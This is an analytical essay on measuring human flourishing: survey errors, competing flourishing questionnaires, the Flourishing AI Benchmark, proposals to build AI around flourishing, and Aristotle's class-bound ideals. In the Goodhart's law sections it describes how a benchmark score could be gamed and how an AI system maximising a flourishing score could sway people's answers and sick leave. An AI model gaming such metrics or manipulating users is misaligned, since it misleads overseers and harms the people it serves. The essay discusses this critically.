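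Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, avoided this problem in a study of the 2008 American presidential election. A week before the vote, they asked people to predict, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be about the result a week after it. The 73 supporters of John McCain predicted an average of 1.9 if Barack Obama won. After he won, they reported an average of 2.7. They had overestimated their unhappiness, but only modestly, and someone who predicts a score close to 1 has little room to err in the other direction.

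The researchers also asked people to recall their predictions. The McCain supporters remembered an average of 2.4, which made their error look about two-thirds smaller than it was. Nineteen fans of the losing team in the Super Bowl made a similar mistake. In another study, 52 students recalled how happy they had expected to be if Obama became the Democratic candidate. Those listening to a sombre piece by Mahler remembered lower expectations than those listening to Mozart (5.5 against 6.8), though the difference was only just statistically significant. People seem to infer what they had expected partly from how they feel now.

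Misremembering predictions about happiness could make it hard to learn from experience. Meyvis and his colleagues asked 40 students to name an important purchase they were considering and to predict how happy they would be at the end of term with and without it. The students expected it to make a large difference, but the 11 who made the purchase ended up no happier than the 29 who didn't. Those who remembered their predictions fairly accurately lowered their general estimate of how much purchases affect happiness by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, while those who misremembered badly lowered it by only 0.3. In a final experiment, with jellybeans, reminding people of their original predictions helped them adjust later ones.

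Railton hoped people would discover their interests by trial and error, as Lonnie did after milk made him feel terrible. But a man who buys a bigger house and then forgets how happy he expected to be has no reason to think he made a mistake. Tooming and Miyazono accept that people usually predict correctly whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant. Most errors are about how strong a feeling will be and, especially, how long it will last. The lawyer probably knows she would hate being dismissed, but not whether she would still be upset the following spring.

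### Judging a life as a whole

It seems hard to be wrong about one's own life satisfaction, because it consists in one's own judgement. When the lawyer says "very well" and means it, that is how she judges her life, though she might have judged it differently an hour later. Skidelsky mentions research in which finding a dime affected people's satisfaction with their lives, although he thinks good survey design can remove such noise.

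The best-known evidence that passing moods affect how people rate their lives is a 1983 study by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. People they telephoned on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives than people they telephoned on rainy days. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather, presumably because people then realised why they felt gloomy. The samples were small, and in 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared daily weather records with answers from more than a million Americans over five years. Most kinds of weather had no detectable effect, and the rest had tiny effects. Lucas and Lawless did not repeat the original experiment, but their results make it unlikely that passing moods of this sort distort surveys very much.

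A steady answer can still be wrong, so researchers look for other signs that people who call themselves satisfied or happy really are, such as the fact that they smile more. But we count smiling as a sign of happiness only because we already have some idea of who is happy. Skidelsky compares this with the history of the thermometer, as told by the philosopher Hasok Chang. People first trusted thermometers because the readings mostly matched how hot or cold things felt. Later they could use thermometers to correct those feelings, as when lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand. If the readings had never matched what people felt, nobody would have had any reason to think that thermometers measured temperature.

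Skidelsky concludes that surveys can refine common sense but can't overturn most of it. For example, one survey-based estimate puts the loss of happiness from unemployment a fifth higher than the loss from divorce. When two researchers found that Louisiana ranked high for life satisfaction despite Hurricane Katrina, they checked the figure against other data and advised caution. Their caution was sensible because many of the unhappiest residents may have left the state. But if most people share a mistaken belief about what makes life good, they may use the same reasoning to reject accurate survey results. Skidelsky allows that a surprising result could persuade us if someone explained it, for instance by showing that the hurricane had brought neighbours together.

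### Comparing the four judgements

People can go wrong in more ways about some of these things than others.

| Source of error | Momentary pain | Mood | Life satisfaction | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Rare if the pain is severe | Yes, especially background anxiety | Yes, if only part of life comes to mind | Yes |
| Memory | Only in later reports | Yes, for "this month" or "usually" | Yes | Yes |
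| Prediction | No | Only for lasting tendencies | Sometimes, if hopes affect the judgement | Yes, for the years ahead |
| Standards of comparison | Only when choosing a number | Mainly when choosing a word or number | Yes | Yes |
| False belief about the world | No, except about the cause | Rarely, since the mood is real even if the belief is false | It can make the judgement unfounded, though the satisfaction is real | Yes, on any theory that counts more than experience |

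This doesn't tell us how often people make each mistake, which depends on what we ask. A man may easily be wrong about whether his mood last Tuesday was a six or a seven, but a woman with no friends, poor health and work she despises is unlikely to be wrong about whether she is flourishing. If we ask people only whether they are in agony or whether their lives are utter failures, most answers to both questions will probably be right.

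What the businessman could have been wrong about depends on the theory of flourishing too. On a desire theory, he was wrong only about whether he had the affection he wanted, but on an objective list theory he could also have been wrong about what was worth wanting.

### When a judgement has several parts

Suppose that flourishing requires four things: good health, close friends, worthwhile work and a generally good mood. A woman has all four, and she judges each correctly nine times in ten. If her errors are independent, so that a mistake about one thing makes a mistake about another no more likely, the chance that she is right about all four is

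0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

About a third of the time, she will be wrong about whether she is flourishing, but she is wrong about her mood only a tenth of the time. This seems to support the view that people know their feelings better than their flourishing.

But she thinks she isn't flourishing when she is, and critics of contentment worry about the opposite mistake. A man who is healthy and cheerful and has good work but no real friends will wrongly conclude that he is flourishing only if he is wrong about his friends and right about the other three things. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 7 per cent, so his overall verdict is slightly more reliable than his judgement of any one part. If he lacks two of the four, the chance falls below 1 per cent.

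The result changes again if flourishing is an average, so that strong friendships can make up for poor health. Suppose the woman scores each of the four parts out of ten and is typically wrong by two points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the typical error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. Her average of four scores will typically be wrong by one point, so she would know her flourishing better than she knows any single part of it. We therefore can't say whether people are more often wrong about flourishing than about mood until we know how the parts of flourishing combine.

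Both calculations also assume that errors are independent, but real errors often have a common source. If the woman is so contented that she scores everything 1.5 points too high, her average will also be 1.5 points too high, however many questions she answers. Shared errors also make people more likely to believe wrongly that they have everything. Suppose one man in ten thinks that everything in his life is fine whatever the facts, and the other nine make no mistakes. A man who lacks two of the four things then has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that he is flourishing, compared with less than 1 per cent if his errors were independent. Similarly, Kagan's businessman was wrong about his marriage, his children, his reputation and his firm because he took everyone at their word.

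## Whether flourishing questionnaires measure the same thing, and their use as targets

Psychologists who study flourishing usually ask people about several parts of their lives and combine the answers into a score. Health researchers use these scores to compare groups, and some AI researchers now want to build systems that raise people's scores. Both uses make sense only if a higher score means a better life. To combine results from different questionnaires, researchers also have to know that the questionnaires measure the same thing.

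### How a flourishing score is made

In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, published the Flourishing Index. He defined flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. No questionnaire could cover every aspect, so he looked for goods that nearly everyone wants for their own sake and settled on five: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships.

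People answer two questions about each of five areas of life on a scale from 0 to 10. For relationships, they say how content they are with their friendships, and whether their relationships are as satisfying as they would like. For character, they say whether they always act to promote good, and whether they can give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. The ten answers give a total out of 100. A longer version adds two questions about worrying over money, food, safety and housing. VanderWeele treats financial security as a way of keeping the other goods rather than as a good in itself.

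The contented lawyer might answer like this:

| Domain | Her two answers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | 8, 9 | 17 |
| Physical and mental health | 7, 8 | 15 |
| Meaning and purpose | 9, 9 | 18 |
| Character and virtue | 7, 10 | 17 |
| Close relationships | 7, 7 | 14 |

She scores 81 out of 100, or 101 out of 120 on the longer version if she has no money worries. Her ten for giving up some happiness now for more later counts as a virtue, although a friend might say this habit is exactly what is wrong with her life. Her sevens for relationships show that she is fairly content to have dinner with her friends once a month, but not whether she should be. Kagan's businessman, who didn't know that his wife, children and business partner were all deceiving him, would have given his relationships tens.

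Other questionnaires have the same limitation. *Measurement of flourishing* (Rule, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of two medical databases that found seven questionnaires designed to measure flourishing in adults. In all seven, people rate themselves, and the designers treat flourishing mainly as how people see their own lives. Objective list theorists can still use the scores, but only as self-reports that may be mistaken.

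### What the lists contain

In 1989 the psychologist Carol Ryff proposed one of the earliest lists, with six items: self-acceptance, autonomy, personal growth, positive relationships, purpose in life, and "environmental mastery", which means managing one's daily affairs well. The sociologist Corey Keyes later added pleasant feelings and five questions about society, including whether the respondent contributes to it and whether it is improving. The psychologist Ed Diener left feelings out of his short Flourishing Scale because he wrote it to be used alongside separate measures of them. Seligman's list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment became the PERMA-Profiler, named after the initials.

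| Topic | Ryff | Keyes | Diener | Seligman | VanderWeele |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close relationships | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meaning or purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competence or accomplishment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pleasant feelings | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy and personal growth | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Moral character | No | No | One question | No | Yes |
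| Physical health | No | No | No | Asked but not counted | Yes |
| The state of society | No | Yes | No | No | No |

All five questionnaires include relationships and meaning, which is some evidence that their designers had a common idea in mind. But their differences could easily change who scores higher. A nun who has taken a vow of obedience might do well on VanderWeele's questions about character and purpose but badly on Ryff's about autonomy. A novelist with a chronic illness might do well on Ryff's questions about autonomy but badly on VanderWeele's about health. Keyes's questionnaire takes points off for believing that society is getting worse, even if that belief is correct.

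The scoring rules differ too. Diener adds up eight answers and sets no cutoff for flourishing. Keyes asks fourteen questions about the past month and counts a person as flourishing if, every day or almost every day, she had at least one of three good feelings and at least six of eleven signs of functioning well. Someone with only five of those signs does not count as flourishing, even if she had all three good feelings every day.

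### How far the scales agree

Psychologists often distinguish "hedonic" well-being, which covers pleasant feeling and usually life satisfaction, from "eudaimonic" well-being, which includes growth, meaning and functioning well. They broadly agree on how to measure the hedonic kind. But Trainor and Bundon report in *Clarifying concepts* (2023) that Frank Martela and Kennon Sheldon counted at least 45 ways of measuring eudaimonic well-being, which used at least 63 psychological constructs in total. Trainor and Bundon conclude that researchers can hardly compare findings. In their own field, sport psychology, some researchers measured only how energetic athletes felt and then drew conclusions about the athletes' eudaimonic well-being as a whole.

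Government statisticians have had similar trouble. In 2013 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended that national surveys include a question about meaning or purpose. Abdallah and Mahoney (2024), in *Measuring Eudaimonic Components of Subjective Well-being*, report that by 2023 all but four members had asked some version of it, though only six asked it regularly and the wording varied. They propose measuring twelve elements, including a core set of four. They also separate eudaimonia from "eudaimonic feelings", such as the feeling that one's life has meaning, and recommend that surveys measure the feelings. This is a sensible limit for a survey, but it leaves open whether the feelings are justified.

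In 2014 Lucy Hone and colleagues tested how often flourishing questionnaires disagree about the same person, using answers from about 10,000 adults in New Zealand. They compared the definitions of Keyes, Diener and Seligman with one by Felicia Huppert and Timothy So, who had listed ten features of a good life as opposites of the symptoms of depression and anxiety. The share counted as flourishing was 24 per cent by Huppert and So's definition, 39 per cent by Keyes's, 41 per cent by Diener's and 47 per cent by Seligman's. At least 23 per cent of the sample were therefore flourishing by Seligman's definition but not by Huppert and So's.

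Much of this disagreement may come from where the researchers set the cutoff for flourishing, rather than from different ideas of the good life. Diener had set no cutoff for his scale, so Hone and colleagues had to choose one. Two teachers who rank the same pupils identically can still pass different numbers of them if one requires 50 marks and the other 70. To find out whether the scales measure the same thing, we have to compare the scores themselves.

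Ploke, Batinic and Stieger (2024), in *Evaluating flourishing*, describe a Latvian study that did this for the same four scales and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70. They say such figures suggest the scales may be interchangeable, which seems too generous. If scores follow a bell curve and two scales correlate at 0.7, fewer than half of the people in the top tenth on one scale will be in the top tenth on the other. This level of agreement may be good enough for comparing the averages of large groups, but it is a poor basis for judging whether any one person is flourishing.

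Ploke and colleagues then compared the four questionnaires item by item. They gave all four to 698 German-speaking adults, mostly Austrians, and used a statistical model to estimate what the answers had in common. They treated this common element as the centre of flourishing and mapped each question's distance from it. Huppert and So's questions were closest to the centre, while the other three questionnaires covered a wider area. They found all four useful, and recommend Huppert and So's for measuring the core idea and the others for a broad picture.

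But the centre depends on which questionnaires go into the analysis. Ploke and colleagues didn't include VanderWeele's index, and if they had, its questions about health and character might have moved the centre or turned out to be far from it. If the character questions were far from it, that would show only that people's answers about character are less closely related to their other answers, not that character matters less to flourishing than optimism does.

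*Understanding psychological flourishing across the lifespan*, a review by Wang, Akhter and Tan (2026), argues that the PERMA-Profiler and VanderWeele's index measure different things under the same name. Psychologists call this a "jingle" problem, and they call the reverse, different names for the same thing, a "jangle" problem. Wang and colleagues reason that Seligman thinks of flourishing as a psychological state, while VanderWeele thinks of it as an achievement across several areas of life, judged by standards of value.

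They are probably right about the theories. But they don't test whether the scores differ, and VanderWeele's index also relies on self-reports. The same review finds that all the main theories include good feelings, meaningful activity and close relationships. So people who score well on one questionnaire may usually score well on the other, even if Seligman and VanderWeele would explain the result differently.

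### Why a high correlation is not enough

There is also evidence of a jangle problem. In 2016 David Disabato and colleagues analysed the answers of more than 7,600 people in 109 countries to questions about hedonic well-being (happiness and life satisfaction) and to Ryff's questions about eudaimonic well-being (purpose, growth and the rest). After allowing for random error in the answers, they estimated a correlation of 0.96 between the two, and they doubted that psychologists had been measuring two kinds of well-being.

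The result suggests that questionnaires won't find many people who are happy but not flourishing. If two scores put people in almost the same order, the second adds little information. But happiness and flourishing could still be different things. The lengths of people's left and right feet are closely correlated, yet an accident can change one without the other.

Two different things can be correlated because one causes the other. Friends and purposeful work tend to make people cheerful, and cheerful people find it easier to make friends. VanderWeele and the mathematician Charles Batty have shown that if one factor keeps influencing another over time, a survey taken at a single moment can make the two look like a single factor. To tell whether there are one or two, researchers would need to follow people for years or change one of the factors in an experiment.

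Shared errors can also create a correlation. If some people take a rosy view of everything, they will score both their mood and their purpose in life too high, and correcting for random error doesn't remove this bias. A researcher could reduce it by also asking people's friends about them, or by checking how often they actually see those friends.

A correlation can also fail when circumstances change. Suppose that in ordinary life, people with many friends are nearly always happier than people with few. If a new drug made everyone cheerful without giving anyone more friends, a person's cheerfulness would no longer indicate whether they had many friends.

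### How psychologists check a questionnaire

A questionnaire's construct validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. To test this, psychologists usually choose a definition, write questions to fit it, and give them to a large number of people. They keep the questions whose answers correlate, and check that the scores are fairly stable over time. Then they check whether the scores are related to other measures as expected, for example whether people with high flourishing scores are less often depressed.

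The philosopher Anna Alexandrova criticised this procedure in a 2016 paper with Haybron and in a book the following year. She argues that psychologists spend most of their effort on the statistics and very little on whether the definition is a good account of well-being, though she doesn't think the procedure is wrong in principle. They may cite Aristotle in the introduction, but if the statistical results look good, hardly anyone checks whether the questions are about the right things.

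A questionnaire about the wrong things could pass every statistical test. In the society that believes the best life is one of conquest, psychologists might ask people how many battles they have won, how much their neighbours fear them and how often they think of glory. The answers would probably correlate with one another and stay fairly stable over time. They would also correlate with life satisfaction, since people who live up to their society's ideal tend to be pleased with themselves. The psychologists could then report that their questionnaire was a valid measure of flourishing.

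Psychologists have a reasonable defence. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who introduced construct validity, argued that many things psychologists study have no perfect measure to check a new one against. A researcher has to start with a rough theory, predict how the scores should behave, and revise the theory or the questionnaire when the predictions fail. Thermometers were developed in much the same way. Defenders can also reply that some psychologists take theory seriously. Ryff built her list from earlier psychologists' accounts of maturity and mental health, and VanderWeele gave reasons for choosing his five domains.

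A theory of well-being can also explain a correlation that seems to count against it. In 2018 Fallon Goodman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between scores on Seligman's five elements and ordinary measures of how satisfied and happy people were. Seligman replied that he would expect people who had the five elements to be satisfied and happy, because he had meant them as the building blocks of well-being and never as a separate kind of it.

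The reply may be right, but the statistics can't settle the matter, because if the correlation had been low, Seligman could have said that he had discovered something happiness surveys miss. Cronbach and Meehl's method works best when a theory makes predictions that could clearly fail, but the prediction that flourishing people will be happier would hold for almost any list of good things. The method also wouldn't expose the conquerors' mistake, because their results would match their expectations.

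### Scoring AI models for flourishing

Some AI researchers have turned these definitions into goals. In July 2025 Gloo, a technology company that works with churches and other religious organisations, published the Flourishing AI Benchmark. It is meant to measure how well language models, the systems behind chatbots, help people to flourish. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the six domains of VanderWeele's longer index and adds faith and spirituality as a seventh.

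VanderWeele had treated religious community, like family, work and education, as a way to flourish rather than a part of flourishing. Hilliard and colleagues cite surveys by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, in which active churchgoers tended to do better in other parts of life. This suggests that churchgoing helps people, but exercise also helps people and has no domain of its own. Hilliard and colleagues also say that many religious people regard communion with God as central to flourishing, which is a better reason to give religion its own domain. Finnis and Nussbaum disagreed on this point.

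The test has 1,229 questions, and a model's score comes from these steps:

1. The model answers multiple-choice questions in each domain, and the percentage of correct answers is its objective score.
2. It answers open questions, such as how a person can tell if she is isolating herself too much. Another language model, instructed to act as an expert in that domain, marks each answer with 25 yes-or-no questions. The average mark is the subjective score.
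3. The judges for the other domains mark the same answer if they think it is relevant to theirs. For instance, advice about saving for retirement might also get a mark for relationships if it suggests talking to one's family. The average of these marks is the "tangential" score.
4. The geometric mean of the three scores is the model's score for the domain, and the geometric mean of the seven domains is its overall score.

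The geometric mean of seven numbers is the seventh root of their product. It is lower than the ordinary average when the numbers are not all equal, and it is zero if any of them is zero. Hilliard and colleagues chose it so that a model's excellent scores in some domains couldn't make up for a terrible score in another.

Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 72, and no model reached the target of 90, which they call somewhat arbitrary. The models did best on finance, averaging 81, and worst on faith, averaging 35. o3 scored 87 for character, 79 for relationships, 43 for faith, 88 for finance, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning and 83 for health. Developers have released several newer generations since then, so these results are of little use for judging current models, but they show how the test works.

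The geometric mean made little difference here, since the ordinary average of o3's seven scores is 73. The choice of domains mattered more, because o3's overall score would have been 78 without faith. o3 answered 74 per cent of the multiple-choice questions on faith correctly, so a lack of knowledge about religion doesn't explain its low score in that domain. It got 43 for its answers to open questions about faith, and only 25 for answers about other subjects that the faith judge considered relevant.

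The test gives two scores for character, one for multiple-choice questions and one for open answers, and it isn't clear that either score measures it. On average, models got 32 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right but scored 87 for their open answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 6 per cent and 85. It would have done better on the multiple-choice questions by guessing among the four options, so they must partly measure something other than moral knowledge. These questions make up more than a fifth of the whole test, and they ask which actions are clearly wrong by ordinary American standards as of 2020. The high marks for open answers may be no more reliable, because GPT-4o mini was one of the judges.

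Some of the marking is also odd. The judge's yes-or-no questions have different weights, and 12 of the available points depend on whether an answer refers to or agrees with the domain's principles. The published weights add up to 30.25, but full marks in the formula are 32.5, so a perfect open answer would apparently score only 93.

Hilliard and colleagues admit that the benchmark can't show whether a model's advice helps anyone flourish, because that would require following people over time. They planned to compare the judges' marks with those of human experts and to make the questions more balanced. Until someone does this, a high score mainly shows that one language model rated another's answers highly.

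### Goodhart's law

A test like this may be informative as long as nobody tries too hard to do well on it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply his observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target.

Suppose a school finds that pupils who say they are content with their friendships usually have good friends. The head teacher then promises to raise the contentment score. She could help lonely pupils meet each other, or run classes that teach them to expect less from friendship. Either might raise the score, but after the classes, a high score would no longer be good evidence that a pupil had friends.

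The law applies even if everyone is honest. Suppose a government tries a thousand programmes, and each measured gain in flourishing is the true gain plus a random error. If true gains and errors follow bell curves with the same spread, programmes that measure six points above the mean will have true gains that average only three points above it. The programmes at the top of the list are partly good and partly lucky, and the higher a programme's measured gain, the more points of it tend to come from luck.

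A developer could raise a model's score on the Flourishing AI Benchmark without improving its advice. The tangential score averages only the answers that a judge rates as relevant. If a model briefly mentions prayer in an answer about grief, the faith judge may give it a low mark, but if the model leaves prayer out, the judge may not mark the answer at all. So a model could improve its faith score by never mentioning religion in passing, which is surely the opposite of what Gloo wanted. The geometric mean stops a developer from ignoring a whole domain, but it would not prevent this, because it doesn't correct a misleading score within a domain.

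### Proposals to build AI around flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should do more than prevent harm. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares AI safety research to psychology before Seligman, when psychologists knew much more about mental illness than about living well. They accept, as Popper did, that it is easier to agree on which harms to avoid than on which goods to pursue. But they think a system that avoids every known harm could still flatter its users or waste their time.

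Laukkonen and colleagues also accept that what makes a life good may vary with culture, stage of life and circumstances, so they don't offer a single definition of flourishing for every system to pursue. They want users and communities to decide what an AI system should help them with, and many institutions to share oversight of these systems. One person might choose a system that simply follows instructions, and another might choose one that holds her to her long-term goals. They warn that a system could become paternalistic if it steered people without their knowledge or treated well-being as one quantity to maximise.

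This is a good way to limit the damage from Goodhart's law, because a mistake in one definition would not affect everyone. But developers would still have to find out whether their systems were helping. If they judged this by how much users liked the systems, user approval would become a new target, subject to the same law. This approach also gives little help to people who are wrong about their own good. The lawyer might choose a system that does as she asks and helps her fit more work into her seventy hours.

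The research project Florea AI is looking for better evidence than users' immediate approval. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes the project's July 2026 workshop in Toronto. Participants discussed a proposed mode that people could switch on and that developers would judge by longer-term results, such as lasting progress, fewer regrets and whether the system disagrees with users when it should. Regret is a better test than a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, though someone who has got used to a bad choice may not regret it.

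*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. Ruan and Teubner work at the Harvard programme that VanderWeele directs, and Bremen works for the consulting firm WTW. They argue that surveys are too slow and expensive for companies adopting AI quickly, and propose combining surveys with proxy indicators, figures that companies and governments can track in real time as signs of how people are doing. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Their suggested indicators include sickness absence, savings, volunteering, divorce rates, birth rates and the share of people who practise mindfulness.

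Many of these measures could mislead. Ruan and colleagues themselves point out that sickness absence may rise because people are less healthy or because it has become easier to take time off. A company trying to improve the figure could make its staff afraid to take sick leave. A fall in the divorce rate might mean that marriages are happier or that fewer people can afford to leave.

Ruan and colleagues also define a "Return on Flourishing", the change in flourishing divided by the cost of producing it. Even with perfect measurements, this ratio can favour a small benefit over a much larger one. A poster that costs £1 and raises flourishing by 0.01 points has a return of 0.01 per pound. A counselling service that costs £200 and raises it by a whole point has a return of only 0.005 per pound, although it does a hundred times as much good.

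They don't recommend relying on the ratio alone. They say that an organisation should normally expand its use of an AI system only if five conditions hold:

1. The overall return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
2. No important dimension of flourishing falls below a level agreed in advance.
3. No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
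4. The result stays much the same under other reasonable weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about causes.
5. The system does at least as well as any feasible alternative.

In their example, an imaginary company introduces AI and produces 15 per cent more with 12 per cent fewer errors, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning in their jobs. The company would have to redesign the work before going further, whatever the total score.

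This is the only one of these proposals with explicit rules against the failures that Goodhart's law describes. The minimum levels do roughly what the geometric mean does in Gloo's benchmark, but the fourth condition goes further. A company that frightened its staff out of taking sick leave would improve its absence figures, but a confidential survey of staff health would probably show no improvement. This check works best if managers don't know in advance which other measures the evaluators will use, or can't influence those measures.

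But Ruan and colleagues weaken this protection by also suggesting that flourishing be part of the objective AI systems are designed to maximise, with its weight increasing as material scarcity declines. A system that could affect people's answers, sick leave and choice of hobbies would have many ways to raise the score, some of which would help nobody. They say that their measure is not ready for this use and that nobody has yet tested the framework in a real organisation. It would be safer to use the measures to check what a system has done than to reward the system for raising them.

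Even a check can mislead if it covers only the people who have stayed. The lawyer's firm could raise its average score by hiring cheerful people and encouraging miserable ones to leave, without anyone's life getting better. Evaluators applying Ruan and colleagues' third condition would notice this only if they kept in touch with the people who had left.

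## Separating human goods from the ideals of a class or culture

Everyone who has listed the parts of a good life has belonged to some class and culture, so we may suspect that any such list describes what people like its author happen to admire. Aristotle is a good test case because he wrote the most influential account of flourishing and shared many of the prejudices of well-off Greek men.

### What Aristotle's theory can do without

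In Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes the great-souled man, who thinks he deserves great honours and is right. He walks slowly, speaks in a deep voice and likes to own beautiful things that bring no profit. He is glad to do favours but ashamed to receive them. In Book I, Aristotle says that a man who is very ugly, low-born, or alone and childless can't fully flourish (be *eudaimon*).

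Aristotle is harsher in the *Politics*, where he says that citizens of the best city should not be craftsmen, traders or farmers, because virtue and politics require leisure. Slaves do much of the work that makes this leisure possible, and he says they have no share in *eudaimonia*. He thought that some people were slaves by nature because they could not deliberate, and that women could deliberate but without authority.

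Aristotle held that people flourish by acting virtuously over a complete life, with enough external goods, such as friends and money, to do so. In *Practical Eudaimonia*, Snow (2020) keeps this outline but changes the details. She removes noble birth and good looks from the external goods and adds clean water, adequate health care, and being and feeling safe. She also adds humility to the virtues and thinks there is a case for adding resilience.

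Snow says the lists should suit our own time, but a fashion suits its own time too. A better reason for her changes is that people need some goods only because of how their society works. In a city where only the well-born hold office and people shun the ugly, a man may need good birth and good looks to get the chance to act well, just as people need a car in a town without buses. People need clean water, by contrast, in any society.

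Aristotle's exclusion of women and slaves is also easy to drop, because it rests on false claims about what they can do. His theory is more consistent without it. If people flourish by using their reason well, and women can reason as well as men, then he should have concluded that Greek cities harmed women by keeping them out of politics.

Leisure is a more difficult case. Aristotle was right that a potter who works from dawn to dusk has little time for politics or study. But he also noted that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Everyone could have some leisure if machines were better or people shared the work more equally. We can therefore agree with him that leisure matters without accepting how his society provided it.

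It doesn't follow that work is just an obstacle to living well. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre criticised Aristotle for overlooking the excellences of craft and manual labour. He thought we could correct this and keep Aristotle's general account of the virtues. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he made a deeper criticism, arguing that Aristotle's great-souled man is under an illusion of self-sufficiency. Everyone begins life depending on others, and most people do so again when they are ill or old, so we need to be good at receiving help as well as giving it. If MacIntyre is right, we have to change Aristotle's picture of an admirable person as well as take a few items off his list. The result could still be a theory on which people flourish by acting virtuously.

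### What the origin of an ideal shows

An ideal can be sound even if it began as the taste of a small class. For centuries, few people could read except priests, scribes and the rich, but reading is good for a farmer's daughter too.

The origin of an ideal affects how much we can learn from the fact that people hold it. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that leisure is an important part of a good life, and then hear that a certain class praises it. If people in that class would praise leisure 90 per cent of the time were it important, but only 30 per cent of the time were it not, their praise raises the chance to 75 per cent. If they would praise it 90 per cent of the time either way, their praise is not evidence for or against its importance, and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

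Greek gentlemen probably would have praised leisure whether or not it was a human good, because it distinguished them from people who had to work. We can learn more from people without that motive. Nineteenth-century factory workers had no aristocratic standing to protect, and they campaigned for an eight-hour day. They did not campaign for the slow walk and deep voice that Greek gentlemen also admired.

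### Williams's test

People sometimes accept an ideal that mainly benefits someone else. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams (2002) considered societies in which the people at the bottom believe a story that justifies the power of those at the top. He began with the principle that if they believe the story basically because of that power, their acceptance doesn't make the arrangement legitimate, and it is to that extent unjust. He meant the principle to cover the usual case, in which people grumble but still bring up their children to accept the story. A Chinese mother who bound her daughter's feet may be an example.

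The principle needs refining, because power can also produce well-founded beliefs. Many children learn arithmetic only because the law makes them go to school. Williams therefore proposed a critical theory test, which is to ask whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Children who found out why they had to learn arithmetic would still believe that seven times eight is fifty-six.

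We can try the test on an ideal that Aristotle endorsed. He quotes a line from Sophocles which says that silence is a woman's glory. Suppose an Athenian wife believes that she will live best if she quietly obeys her husband. We could examine her belief in four steps:

1. We ask who has power. Athenian men controlled the assembly and the courts, and a woman needed a male guardian to act for her in most legal matters.
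2. We ask who benefits. Her husband does, but Williams warns that this alone doesn't show that men's power caused her belief.
3. We ask how she came to believe it. She probably married in her teens with little education, heard the ideal from her parents and her husband, and risked disgrace if she questioned it.
4. We ask what she would think if she knew all this. She would realise that her family would have taught her to obey whether or not obedience was good for her.

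She would probably give up the belief unless her own experience gave her another reason to hold it. She might still think that raising children is worthwhile if she had found it so herself. The test can therefore separate the parts of an ideal that a person has reason to keep from those she has reason to doubt.

A defender of the arrangement might deny that the wife is worse off. Williams mentions traditional accounts in which men have better careers but women have more personal satisfaction, and an old story that the working classes had fewer goods but would not have appreciated finer ones. He accepts that what counts as an advantage depends partly on local understandings, but points out that we can apply his principle again and ask what caused the workers' lack of appreciation.

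The last step of the test is partly guesswork, since we have to imagine how someone would think if she knew far more about her own upbringing. Aytac (2022) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that Williams's test is about how people form their beliefs, so a belief can fail it even if nobody has dominated the person who holds it. For example, a man might support his government because its power over other people has become part of his identity, although it has never coerced him. Aytac thinks this makes the test unsuitable for deciding whether a state is legitimate. This objection is less of a problem here, because we want to know whether people have good reasons for their ideals, which they can lack without being dominated.

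The test is less useful for judging the ideals powerful people have for themselves. Nobody forced the great-souled man, for example, to think it shameful to accept a favour. Like Railton's ideal adviser, the test may fail to rule out the contented lawyer's wish for high position.

### Agreement between cultures

Another way to test whether an ideal is local is to look for agreement among people with very different backgrounds. Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, argues that Aristotle's method allows for this, even if some of his conclusions are those of a Greek gentleman. Aristotle starts with parts of life that nearly everyone faces, such as danger, bodily appetites and sharing limited resources. He then defines each virtue as whatever it takes to choose and respond well in one of them. People can agree on this "thin" definition and still disagree about the details.

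Nussbaum thinks societies can give competing answers to the same ethical questions, and she compares this to the way people use the word "thunder". They hear a noise in the clouds and then look for an explanation. Someone who says that Zeus makes the noise and someone who gives a scientific account are talking about the same thing, and only one of them is right.

| Part of life | Aristotle's answer | A rival answer |
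|---|---|---|
| Bodily appetites | Enjoy them in moderation | Plato's asceticism |
| Insults and injuries | Limited, controlled anger | The quick temper that many Greeks thought manly |
| One's own worth | Greatness of soul | Christian humility |

On this view, Snow's addition of humility is a proposal about how people should think of their own worth, and it competes with the great-souled man's high opinion of himself. The table also shows that Aristotle criticised Greek ideas about anger, so he did not just repeat what Greeks admired. Nussbaum adds that he had to invent names for several of his virtues because Greek had none.

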